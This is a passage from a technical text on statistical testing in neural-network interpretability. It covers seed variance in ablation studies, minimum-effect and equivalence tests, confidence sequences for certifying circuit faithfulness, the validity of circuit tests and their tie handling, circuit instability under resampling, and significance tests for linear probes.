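The observed effects vary even if this null is true, because we measure each one on a limited number of prompts. With 400 prompts per network and a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, noise alone gives the measured effects a standard deviation of 0.1. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two kinds of game-playing agent over 30 training seeds, separates this noise from the variance due to the seed, the map, and the combination of the two. In an ablation study, prompt templates can take the place of maps.

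With one variance and many seeds, the half-and-half chi-square mixture gives the correct cutoff of 2.71. If both seeds and templates add variance, the test for one variance depends on the other, which may be close to zero or account for nearly all of the variation. In *Universal inference for variance components*, Zhang, Ekvall and Molstad (2025) simulated two such sources with 300 observations. For extreme parameter values, a standard 95% interval covered the true value as little as 88% of the time.

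Their alternative splits the data at random into two parts. They fit the full model to one part, then compare its likelihood on the other part with that of the best model the null allows. The test rejects the null if the full model's likelihood is more than 20 times the null model's. If the normal model is correct, this limits false rejections to 5% for any sample size and any true variances. A less strict version multiplies the cutoff of 20 by a random number between 0 and 1. This gives shorter intervals, but two researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions. The simulations used this version, and its intervals covered the true value about 97.5% of the time, so they were still somewhat wider than necessary.

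Zhang and colleagues also analysed data from three operators who each measured ten electrical resistors twice. An ablation study with three seeds and ten templates would have the same design. The table gives their 95% intervals for the standard deviation between operators.

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 11.5 |
| Profile likelihood | 3.6 to 21.3 |
| Bootstrap | 1.2 to 12.3 |
| Split likelihood ratio | 2.4 to 78.8 |

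Only the last interval has a guarantee, and it is extremely wide because three operators are too few to estimate the variation between operators well. We would need more seeds to narrow it, since running more prompts through three networks would not help much.

Random choices within an experiment can cause similar variation in its results. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares ablating selected heads with ablating randomly chosen ones. Across eight random choices in one language model, the results had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

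### Testing against a threshold

Two networks trained from different seeds will almost never respond identically to an ablation, and almost no ablation leaves every output unchanged. We can therefore expect to reject a null of exactly zero once we have enough data. *Testing relevant hypotheses in functional time series via self-normalization* (Dette, Kokot and Volgushev, 2018) traces this objection to exact nulls back to Joseph Berkson in 1938. It replaces the null that the effect size $d$ is zero with a minimum-effect null, $d\le\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest effect we would still consider unimportant.

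Suppose we set $\Delta$ at 0.01 nats before the experiment. The average divergence of 0.001 in the earlier example is 90 standard errors below this threshold, so the test gives no evidence of an important effect. We can also reverse the hypotheses and test the null that the average divergence is at least 0.01. A t-test easily rejects this null, so the same data that gave $t=10$ against zero support the claim that the effect is negligible.

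This second conclusion can be wrong if the sample misses rare prompts with large effects. If the ablation produces a divergence of 20 nats on one prompt in 1,000, those prompts alone raise the true average to 0.02 nats. A sample of 400 prompts misses all of them 67% of the time, and the t-test then gives the wrong answer.

For signed effects, the null becomes $|\mu|\le\Delta$. We can reject it when the average effect is more than 1.645 standard errors above $\Delta$ or below $-\Delta$. The test's size is about 5% if $\Delta$ is at least one standard error. As $\Delta$ shrinks toward zero, false rejections become likely on both sides, and the size approaches 10%.

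#### A threshold for a squared distance

A positive threshold also helps with squared distances. Dette and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, their test almost never rejects if the true squared distance is below $\Delta$, rejects 5% of the time if it equals $\Delta$, and almost always rejects if it is larger. The variance formula fails when the true distance is zero, but the estimate is far below $\Delta$, so the test still almost never rejects. If we set $\Delta=0$, the test no longer has the right error rate.

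But the sample must be large relative to the number of dimensions. In the example with 768 activations, suppose $\Delta=0.5$ and the true distance is zero. With 1,000 prompts, the uncorrected estimate averages 0.768, so the test almost always rejects a true null. The unbiased estimate removes this bias, but we still need both terms of its variance. When the true squared distance is exactly 0.5, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.045, while the full formula gives 0.059. A 5% test that uses only the first term therefore rejects about 11% of the time.

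#### Choosing the threshold

*Pivotal tests for relevant differences in the second order dynamics* (2020) recommends basing the threshold on the scientific purpose of the study. *Size-Matched Nulls* set a margin of 0.10 percentage points for the difference in accuracy between ablation and scrambling, after a pilot but before the main experiments. The main experiments supported this choice, because the damage from different random scramblings of one block typically had a standard deviation of about half the margin. In the smallest model, the 90% interval for the average difference ran from −0.044 to 0.016, so the paper concluded that ablation and scrambling were equivalent within the margin.

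An absolute margin is easier to meet in a network where ablation does little damage. *Size-Matched Nulls* therefore also reports results using a margin relative to the damage, but the researchers set this second margin after seeing the first results and treat it as descriptive.

If we can't justify a particular threshold, we can report a confidence bound instead. *Measuring deviations from spherical symmetry* (2025) explains that hypotheses with different thresholds are nested, so we can test them in order and find where the conclusion changes. In the divergence example, the 95% lower bound is 0.00084 nats. We can reject every null with a threshold below that value, and readers can compare the bound with their own threshold.

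### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, tests whether an average score meets a threshold, where each score is between 0 and 1. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and how to score each run. The claim might be that restoring a set of heads recovers at least 90% of the behaviour on average.

The method also remains valid when researchers check results during an experiment. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if we fix the number of runs in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every run, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true average, so we can stop as soon as the lower end of an interval passes the threshold.

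Asiaee compares two ways to build these sequences. One extends Hoeffding's inequality by splitting the 5% error allowance across all sample sizes, with the share for sample size $n$ proportional to $1/n^2$. After 2,000 runs, its interval extends 0.070 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.030 for a Hoeffding interval with a sample size fixed in advance. Neither width depends on how much the scores vary.

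The other uses bets. For each possible average $m$, we start with one unit of imaginary money and bet on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. After $n$ runs with scores $B_1,\dots,B_n$, we have

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size and direction of the bet, which we choose from earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair and our money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. We therefore exclude any $m$ for which it does. Consistent scores make it easier to win against a wrong $m$, so the intervals shrink faster when the scores vary little.

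Asiaee applied both to circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, with a limit of 2,000 runs. The score was the clipped recovery score from activation patching.

| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 by betting | Runs to certify 0.90 by Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.95 by betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | Not certified | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | Not certified | 1,545 |
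| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

The betting method certified the 13-head circuit at 0.90 after 102 runs, while the Hoeffding method needed 1,875. The betting method caps the size of each bet, so by our calculation even a circuit with perfect scores would need about 62 runs. The Hoeffding method did not certify any circuit at 0.95. The three-head circuit passed the 0.90 threshold almost as quickly as the largest one, so passing it is weak evidence of which circuit is better.

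Asiaee checked the coverage on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, not on GPT-2. In 500 repetitions of each setting, the Hoeffding sequences always contained the true value. The 95% betting sequences contained it 99.8% of the time under ordinary sampling. When the experimenter checked the interval after every ten runs and stopped once it excluded a chosen value, coverage fell to 96.6%, still above 95%. A proof guarantees the coverage for any network, provided the prompts are drawn independently. A researcher who scans many components and reports the best one also has to correct for the selection.

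#### What clipping changes

Because Asiaee clips recovery scores to between 0 and 1, the certificate applies to the average of the clipped scores, which can be higher or lower than the unclipped average. If a patch recovers 140% of the behaviour on half of the prompts and 60% on the other half, the average is 100% before clipping and 80% after.

Clipping can also create an apparent effect. Suppose a component's recovery is 20% on half of the prompts and −20% on the rest. The average is zero, but it becomes 10% after negative values are clipped to zero. A clipped score averages zero only if recovery is never positive, so testing whether its average exceeds zero has the same flaw as testing whether a divergence exceeds zero. Testing against a threshold of 0.90 avoids this problem.

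Recovery scores can be large and negative. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) transfers directions in activation space from one language model to another and compares their effects with those of the target model's own directions. In one condition, random directions had an average recovery of −149%, which clipping would have turned into zero. Recovery scores are also unstable when the effect in the denominator is small. Six of the eight weakest results for one set of transferred directions came from a target model whose own direction had one of the smallest effects.

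A certificate also applies only to the stated interventions. In the digit classifier, Asiaee kept the 256 hidden units whose activations varied most and removed the other 256. The test then swapped some of the remaining units' activations between images and checked whether the reduced network made the same predictions as the original. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and the betting method certified at least 90% agreement after 64 runs. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time.

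## Testing a whole circuit

Certified Interventional Fidelity tests how much of a behaviour a circuit recovers. Researchers often claim more, for example that the rest of the network cannot do the task or that the circuit has no superfluous parts. Shi and colleagues turned such claims into five significance tests. None uses a chi-square cutoff, so most of the problems with singular null sets don't arise. But the test for whether the circuit performs as well as the model breaks down when the circuit is perfect, which is a boundary point.

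### Six circuits and five tests

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two are in small transformers that the compiler Tracr built from short programs, so the correct circuits are known in advance. One transformer reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of a given symbol. Researchers found the other four in trained models. GPT-2 small contains the Mary-and-John circuit and a greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Much smaller transformers contain the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

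| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What is random | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Number of prompts on which it does, with a binomial p-value | Prompts | Valid if ties never occur; wrong for a perfect circuit |
| Independence | The model's score is independent of its score without the circuit | A kernel measure of dependence, with a permutation p-value | Prompts and shuffles | Valid after a small correction to the p-value |
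| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing an irrelevant edge in over 90% of comparisons | Number of such comparisons, with a binomial p-value | Added edges | Valid for the prompts used |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Number of random circuits it beats, with a binomial p-value | Random circuits | Valid for the prompts used |
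| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | Number of such comparisons, with a binomial p-value | Random circuits | Valid for the prompts used, but depends on the ablation |

A circuit passes the first three tests if they do not reject the null, and the last two if they reject it. Shi and colleagues used a 5% level throughout, with 100 random circuits for each of the last two tests. The next table gives their 2024 results for the first three.

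| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Independence p-value | Passes minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Not tested | 1.000 | Yes |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Yes |
| Mary-and-John | 24% | 0.01 | No |
| Greater-than | 7% | 0.000 | No |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Reports conflict |

The paper summarises these results with ticks and crosses. The caption says a tick means the test rejected the null, but this must be a mistake. For independence, the compiled circuits have a tick and a p-value of 1.000, while the greater-than circuit has a cross and a p-value of 0.000. The appendix also counts retaining the null of independence as passing, so a tick means the circuit passed. The docstring circuit has a tick for minimality, but the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal.

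### Equivalence and ties

Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score minus the model's score on a random prompt, and say the circuit wins when $\Delta>0$. The null hypothesis is that the probability of a win lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Shi and colleagues compute the p-value by setting this probability to 0.6 and finding the chance that the number of wins is at least as far from half the number of prompts as the observed number. The rejection rate is highest at the ends of the interval, so the test is valid for any number of prompts and conservative inside the interval. With 40 prompts, the test rejects if the circuit wins on at most 10 or at least 30.

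A perfect circuit has the same score as the model on every prompt, so $\Delta$ is always zero and the circuit never wins. With 40 prompts, the formula then gives a p-value of

$$0.6^{40}+0.4^{40}\approx 1.3\times10^{-9}.$$

The test would therefore reject the best possible circuit with great confidence. Shi and colleagues recognise that the sign test cannot be applied to the compiled circuits, which match their models by design, and count these circuits as passing. They also say the null hypothesis is true for these circuits, but the null they wrote down is false, because $P(\Delta>0)$ is zero, which is outside the interval. They meant that the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other, which is true for a perfect circuit.

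The two versions of the null differ whenever ties are common. If the circuit and model win equally often but tie on more than 20% of prompts, each wins on less than 40%, so the written null is false.

If we plot the circuit's probability of winning against its probability of losing, the allowed values form a triangle whose corners are always winning, always losing and always tying. A perfect circuit is at the always-tying corner, which is a boundary point where $\Delta$ has no variance.

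The two common ways to handle ties are to drop them and apply the sign test to the remaining prompts, or to count each tie as half a win. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, of which 980 are ties, and the model wins on 18 of the other 20. If we drop the ties, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.0004 for the null hypothesis that the circuit and the model are equally likely to win. If we count them as half wins, the circuit scores 492 out of 1,000, well inside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The first result shows that the circuit is usually worse when the two differ, and the second shows that they rarely differ. Both methods give sensible results for a perfect circuit, which ties on every prompt, since dropping the ties leaves no evidence against it and counting them as half wins gives a score of exactly 50%.

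Rounding can turn ties into tiny differences, possibly all in the same direction. A researcher should therefore decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie.

No sample can prove that the circuit gives exactly the same output as the model on every prompt. If the outputs match on all 40 prompts in a sample, we can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below 7.2%. With 3,000 prompts, the bound is 0.1%.

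The sign test also ignores how much the circuit and the model differ. A circuit fails if its logit difference is 0.001 lower than the model's on every prompt, but passes if it is 3 higher on half of the prompts and 3 lower on the other half.

#### Passing by default

A circuit that differs from the model can pass the equivalence test if there are too few prompts to detect the difference. With 40 prompts, a circuit that scores below the model on 70% of all prompts would pass about 69% of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

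To get evidence of equivalence, we can reverse the hypotheses, as with the minimum-effect nulls for ablations. The null becomes that $P(\Delta>0)$ is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. Even if $\Delta>0$ on exactly 20 of 40 prompts, the p-value is 0.13, so 40 prompts cannot establish equivalence within this margin.

### Independence of the rest of the network

The independence test asks whether the network's performance without the circuit is related to its normal performance. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Let $u_i$ be the full model's score on prompt $i$, and let $v_i$ be its score after they remove the circuit. A function called a kernel measures how similar two scores are, for example by giving 1 for equal scores and nearly 0 for very different ones. We compute the similarity of every pair of $u$ scores and every pair of $v$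 scores, then centre each set so that a prompt's similarities average zero. If $\tilde k$ and $\tilde l$ are the centred similarities, the statistic is

$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde k(u_i,u_j)\,\tilde l(v_i,v_j).$$

The statistic is large if prompts with similar $u$ scores tend to have similar $v$ scores. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero under independence and positive otherwise, so the null is at a boundary point.

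The statistic is also degenerate under independence. If we fix prompt $i$ and average over a random second prompt, independence lets us average the two similarities separately, and both averages are zero. The contributions of individual prompts, which would otherwise make the estimate approximately normal, therefore vanish. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues show in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* that the estimate has a normal limit if the scores are dependent, but under independence $n\,\widehat{\text{HSIC}}$ converges to a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The squared distance between mean activations behaves the same way, but for HSIC the weights depend on the unknown distributions of both scores, and there can be infinitely many weights.

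The permutation test avoids having to estimate the weights. For $B$ shuffles of the $v$ scores, Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz (2020), in *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC*, prove that the p-value

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with HSIC at least as large}}{B+1}$$

is valid. Their proof does not use any property of HSIC, so the degeneracy does no harm. They also prove that, with a suitable kernel, the test detects any dependence if the sample is large enough.

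Shi and colleagues give a slightly different formula, which leaves out both 1s and counts only shuffles with a strictly larger HSIC. With 100 shuffles, a 5% test then rejects a true null about 5.9% of the time, and about 1% of the time the p-value is exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple tests. Ties cause a worse error. If one of the scores is constant, every shuffle gives the same HSIC, and their formula gives a p-value of 0 where the correct one is 1. Shi and colleagues report 1.000 for the compiled circuits, which suggests their software does not follow the printed formula in this case.

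As an alternative to permutation, Gretton and colleagues approximate the null distribution with a gamma distribution. In their experiments, this did as well as 200 shuffles with about a hundredth of the computation. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) changes the estimate so that it has a standard normal limit under independence. For a few hundred prompts, though, shuffling is fast and does not rely on a large-sample approximation.

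An independence test can mislead researchers even when its p-value is correct. If a compiled model computes its function exactly, its score is the same on every prompt, and a constant is independent of everything, so any proposed circuit would pass, including an empty one. A good circuit could also fail, because the full model and the network without the circuit may both score lower on prompts with unusual names, even if the rest of the network cannot do the task. It is therefore worth reporting how well the network performs without the circuit as well as testing for dependence.

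### Unnecessary edges

The minimality test compares each edge of the circuit with edges from randomly added paths. Shi and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 for the others. To limit false alarms, they divided the 5% significance level by the number of edges they tested, so the evidence against any one edge must be stronger for a large circuit to fail.

The results also depend on how irrelevant the added edges are. For the docstring circuit, removing an added edge barely changed the score, so even a very weak edge could appear necessary. When Shi and colleagues removed edges starting with the least important, they could still drop a few from the docstring circuit without affecting faithfulness. They could remove about 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit.

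Testing one edge at a time can also miss effects that depend on several edges together. Suppose one edge raises the correct logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing either changes the score, but removing both does not. When two edges back each other up, removing either may have no effect as long as the other remains.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains a model so that a behaviour relies on fewer edges. It then tests every subset of edges in 19 circuits small enough to allow this, 5,952 subsets in total. This shows whether a smaller circuit would work on the prompts used, without assuming anything about irrelevant edges. But the number of subsets doubles with each added edge, so a circuit with 50 edges has about a million billion. Retraining also changes the model, so the result may not apply to the original.

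### Comparisons with random circuits

The sufficiency test counts how many of 100 random circuits are less faithful than the proposed one. If the true proportion is 90%, the count has a binomial distribution, with a 5.8% chance of being 95 or more and a 2.4% chance of being 96 or more. The count must therefore be at least 96 for the circuit to pass at the 5% level. We get this cutoff directly from the binomial distribution, without a chi-square approximation.

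With 100 random circuits, the test has limited power near its threshold. A circuit that beats 95% of all random circuits passes only 44% of the time, while one that beats 98% passes 95% of the time. Drawing more random circuits would help, but it would not show whether the result holds on new prompts, because every comparison uses the same set of prompts.

How much the test proves depends on the random circuits used for comparison. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges. Random circuits of the same size as the tested circuit are a much weaker comparison. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models and compared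 each with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit beat all 100, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00003. But they chose the random edges without requiring them to connect, so a set could contain no complete path from input to output.

The partial necessity test works the same way, but compares the damage from removing each circuit. All four circuits from trained models passed when compared with random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include any edge in the model, the docstring circuit failed.

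The ablation method also affects this test. In the two GPT-2 tasks, Shi and colleagues replaced removed activations with those from a corrupted prompt, and removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This can happen because replacing everything makes the network answer the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two computations and can push the score further from normal. The pattern disappeared when they set removed activations to zero instead. A significant result can partly reflect the ablation method, so it helps to repeat the test with a different one.

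### Comparing two circuits that behave identically

Suppose two groups propose different circuits for the same behaviour, and we want to know which is closer to the full model. On each prompt, we can measure how far each circuit's output is from the model's and subtract one distance from the other. If both circuits are fixed in advance, the average difference can have either sign and an ordinary t-test usually works.

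If the circuits behave identically, the t statistic is again zero divided by zero. If they differ on only a few prompts, even a large sample may contain too little information. For example, if they differ on five of 2,000 prompts, a two-sided sign test cannot reach the 5% level, because even five wins out of five gives a p-value of 0.0625.

A harder problem arises when we fit part of each circuit, such as the replacement values for removed activations, to the prompts that we use for the comparison. The differences then contain estimation error. Econometricians study this problem using a test that Quang Vuong proposed in 1989 to compare two fitted statistical models. The null is that both models are equally close to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two fitted log-likelihoods for observation $i$. The statistic is

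$$T=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{\hat\omega},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\hat\omega$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the best versions of the two models are identical, the true variance $\omega^2$ is zero. Both the numerator and the denominator then consist only of estimation error, and $T$ does not have a normal distribution.

In *A nondegenerate Vuong test* (2015), Xiaoxia Shi (not the Shi behind the circuit tests) showed how large the error can be. She compared two regressions on 1,000 observations, one with 15 predictors and one with a single predictor. The null was true, but a nominal 5% test rejected it 31% of the time when $\omega^2$ was zero. The larger model can fit more of the noise, which makes it look better than it is. When $\omega^2$ was 0.031, the test still rejected 14% of the time, so the problem also affects models that are similar but not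 identical.

Vuong's own remedy was to test first whether the variance is zero. *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (2014) explains that this first step tests whether the models can be told apart, and the second tests which fits better. But the first test can reject zero even when the variance is too small for the normal approximation to be accurate. In Xiaoxia Shi's second example, the two-step test also rejected 14% of the time.

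Her alternative corrects the bias in the average difference, adjusts the variance and simulates a new cutoff. In large samples, it keeps the error rate at or below 5% whether the models are identical, similar or very different. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) extends her test to more flexible models without simulated cutoffs. *A Simple Parametric Model Selection Test* (Schennach and Wilhelm, 2017) constructs a statistic that works with ordinary normal cutoffs in every case.

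For circuits, it is often simpler to fit the replacement values on one set of prompts and compare the circuits on another. The fitted circuits are then fixed during the test, and the differences between them on the new prompts are an ordinary sample.

### Finding and testing a circuit on the same prompts

Choosing which edges to include is also a form of fitting. The graph that Bayat Makou and colleagues use for Pythia-160m, a small language model, has 11,467 edges. If no edge had any average effect and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about 570 would appear significant. The researcher therefore has to test the selected edges on fresh prompts, as with the search for paths.

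*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts circuits from 1,000 prompts and measures their accuracy on 200 others. If a circuit is right on 80% of those 200, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 74% to 86%. Bayat Makou and colleagues divide 1,500 prompts into 1,050 for finding edges, 225 for choosing how many to keep and 225 for the final test.

We can use a valid test on fresh prompts to evaluate the particular circuit we found, but not to determine whether another sample would have led to the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that Claudia Shi's group also takes the circuit as given in its tests.

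#### How much the circuit changes

To measure this instability, Méloux and colleagues created 100 bootstrap data sets by resampling their prompts, then repeated the whole search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts.

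Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. But the bootstrap may not accurately show how stable the circuit would be with new data. The average index was 0.790 when they generated new data sets instead, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

The bootstrap is also unreliable for individual edges near the selection cutoff. Suppose an edge's true average score is exactly at the cutoff, so the edge would pass in half of all new samples. As in the earlier problem with path products, bootstrap samples are centred on the estimated score, not the true one, so the share of them in which the edge passes is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

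The search settings also affect which circuit is found. For the greater-than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, changing two settings reduced the circuit from 28 edges to 10, and only three edges appeared in both circuits (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Different settings also gave very different circuits on the Mary-and-John task, but these disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so comparing them reveals little about circuits that work.

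Méloux and colleagues leave open the possibility that there is a single correct circuit. Some of the variation may be sampling noise, which more prompts would reduce. Alternatively, many circuits may fit equally well no matter how much data we collect.

#### Different edges, same behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for such equivalent circuits with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model should output the target. They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a mixed control condition. For each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per condition, each from a new sample of words.

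Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The gap in the average Jaccard index was between 0.013 and 0.032, and its 95% interval excluded zero in every model. This may be evidence that the models process rare and common words differently, but only 1% to 2% of the edges specific to one band appeared in all three of its circuits.

The researchers then tested whether these edges helped mainly with their own band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. This raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. The extra gain on the band itself was statistically significant but small, at 0.016 to 0.029 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. It was no longer significant when they used average values in place of the removed activations. A significant difference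 in edges is therefore not enough to show that two circuits compute something different.

Their result could have arisen because the test couldn't detect real differences. To check this, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the circuit search found differences in both edges and behaviour. In the copying task, the test had 80% power to detect an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones.

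The way researchers run a circuit can also hide such differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge, so they test a larger circuit than they report. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

A model may also use several mechanisms for one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that standard methods average edge scores over all prompts and return one circuit, without testing whether the prompts share a mechanism. If half of the prompts use one set of edges and half use another, averaging can produce a combined circuit that the model never uses on any single prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead finds a circuit for each prompt and keeps the components that appear in at least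 a chosen share of these circuits. This shows how common each component is, but two components that each appear in half of the circuits may never appear together.

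## Testing whether a probe has found anything

The simplest null hypothesis for a probe is that all of its coefficients are zero. This null has no edge, crossing or cusp, but the chi-square rule usually still fails because a probe can have thousands of coefficients and be fitted to only a few hundred examples.

### A regular null with few activations

A logistic probe predicts a yes-or-no label $y$ from $p$ activations:

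$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p)}}.$$

The null hypothesis is $\beta_1=\dots=\beta_p=0$, and the intercept $\beta_0$ can take any value. The null set is therefore a straight line in $(p+1)$-dimensional space, and all its points are regular. The Fisher information is invertible unless one activation is an exact linear combination of the others. With 10 activations and 10,000 examples, the likelihood ratio statistic closely follows Wilks's rule, with 10 degrees of freedom.

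A linear probe predicts a number, such as a city's latitude. The usual F-test of its coefficients is exact if the errors are normal and there are more examples than coefficients. (Probes with hidden layers or a limited rank can have singular nulls, which the next section covers.)

A researcher with thousands of activations can return to this simple case by keeping only their first ten principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The test remains valid as long as the choice of components doesn't depend on the labels, but it will miss any information in the discarded directions.

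### Separating random labels perfectly

Wilks's rule assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed while the number of examples grows. A linear probe with too many parameters can fit even meaningless labels without error. For example, a straight line can separate the two classes in 14 of the 16 possible labelings of four points in a plane.

Several mathematicians worked out the general formula in the 1960s, and it is often called Cover's theorem. Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, reviews it. If the labels of $n$ examples are fair coin flips, a probe with $p$ activations and an intercept can separate them with probability

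$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{p}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This is also the probability of getting at most $p$ heads in $n-1$ coin tosses. It does not depend on how the activations are distributed, as long as they have no exact linear relationships.

With 4,096 activations, the probability that the probe fits random labels perfectly is exactly one half for 8,194 examples. It falls from about 98% with 8,000 examples to about 1% with 8,400. A researcher with fewer than about 8,000 examples can therefore expect the probe to fit random labels perfectly.

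When the classes are separable, the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist, because doubling all the coefficients of a separating probe makes its correct predictions more confident and always raises the likelihood. The log-likelihood approaches zero as the coefficients grow, and with balanced labels the likelihood ratio statistic approaches $2n\ln 2$. For 8,000 examples this is about 11,090, while the 5% cutoff with 4,096 degrees of freedom is about 4,246. The test would reject the null, but the statistic would be the same for any balanced labels that the probe can separate, including random ones.

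Unequal classes make separation easier. Candès and Sur (2018) calculated in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that if 90% of the labels are the same, and the labels are unrelated to normally distributed activations, the maximum likelihood estimate exists only when there are fewer than 0.255 activations per example. A probe with 4,096 activations would then need about 16,000 examples. It would need more if the labels were related to the activations.

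Researchers usually add a penalty on large coefficients, which gives the probe a unique solution even when the classes are separable. But Wilks's rule does not apply to the penalised fit.

### The rescaled chi-square

Even when the estimate exists, the chi-square rule can be badly wrong. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur, Chen and Candès, 2017) studies samples in which $p$ and $n$ both grow while their ratio $\kappa=p/n$ stays fixed below one half. The estimated coefficients then vary more than the classical formula predicts.

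If the activations are independent with variance one, each estimated coefficient $\hat\beta_j$ is approximately normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2/p$. The likelihood ratio statistic for that coefficient is approximately $p\hat\beta_j^2/b$, where $b$ depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood. Combining the two gives

$$\text{LR}\ \approx\ \frac{\tau^2}{b}\,\chi^2_1.$$

We can find $\tau$ and $b$ from $\kappa$ by solving a pair of equations. When $\kappa$ is close to zero, $\tau^2$ and $b$ are both close to $4\kappa$, so the factor is close to one and Wilks's rule holds. When $\kappa=0.3$, the factor is about 1.5.

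To check this, Sur and colleagues simulated 400 data sets of 4,000 examples, giving each example 1,200 normally distributed inputs and a random label. The table shows how often tests of single coefficients rejected the true null. The Bartlett correction is a standard adjustment for small samples.

| Stated level | Ordinary chi-square | With Bartlett correction | Rescaled chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
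| 5% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.75% | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The theorem requires normally distributed activations, balanced labels that are unrelated to any of the activations, and more than two examples per activation. It also covers only a fixed number of coefficients at a time. A researcher could use it to test one neuron's coefficient, but not all 4,096 jointly, and we need the joint test to decide whether the probe has found anything.

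### Other tests and their nulls

Several other tests work with any number of activations, but they do not all have the same null hypothesis.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Claim that a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples | The labels have no link to the activations, so this probe can only guess | This probe can predict the label of new examples |
| Label permutation | The labels have no link to the activations | The activations carry some information about the label |
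| Control task | The probe does no better than it could by memorising an arbitrary label for each word | The real labels are easier to read from the activations than arbitrary ones |
| Random networks | The trained network allows no better accuracy than a random one | The property is easier to read from this network than from a random one |

None of these tests shows that the network uses the information, which takes an intervention such as an ablation.

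### Accuracy on held-out examples

The simplest approach is to train the probe on one set of examples and count its correct answers on another. The probe is then fixed before the test begins, so it doesn't matter how many coefficients it has or whether it fitted the training labels perfectly. If the labels are fair coin flips with no link to the activations, the number of correct answers has a binomial distribution with probability one half. With 200 test examples, a one-sided 5% test rejects the null if the probe gets at least 113 (56.5%) right.

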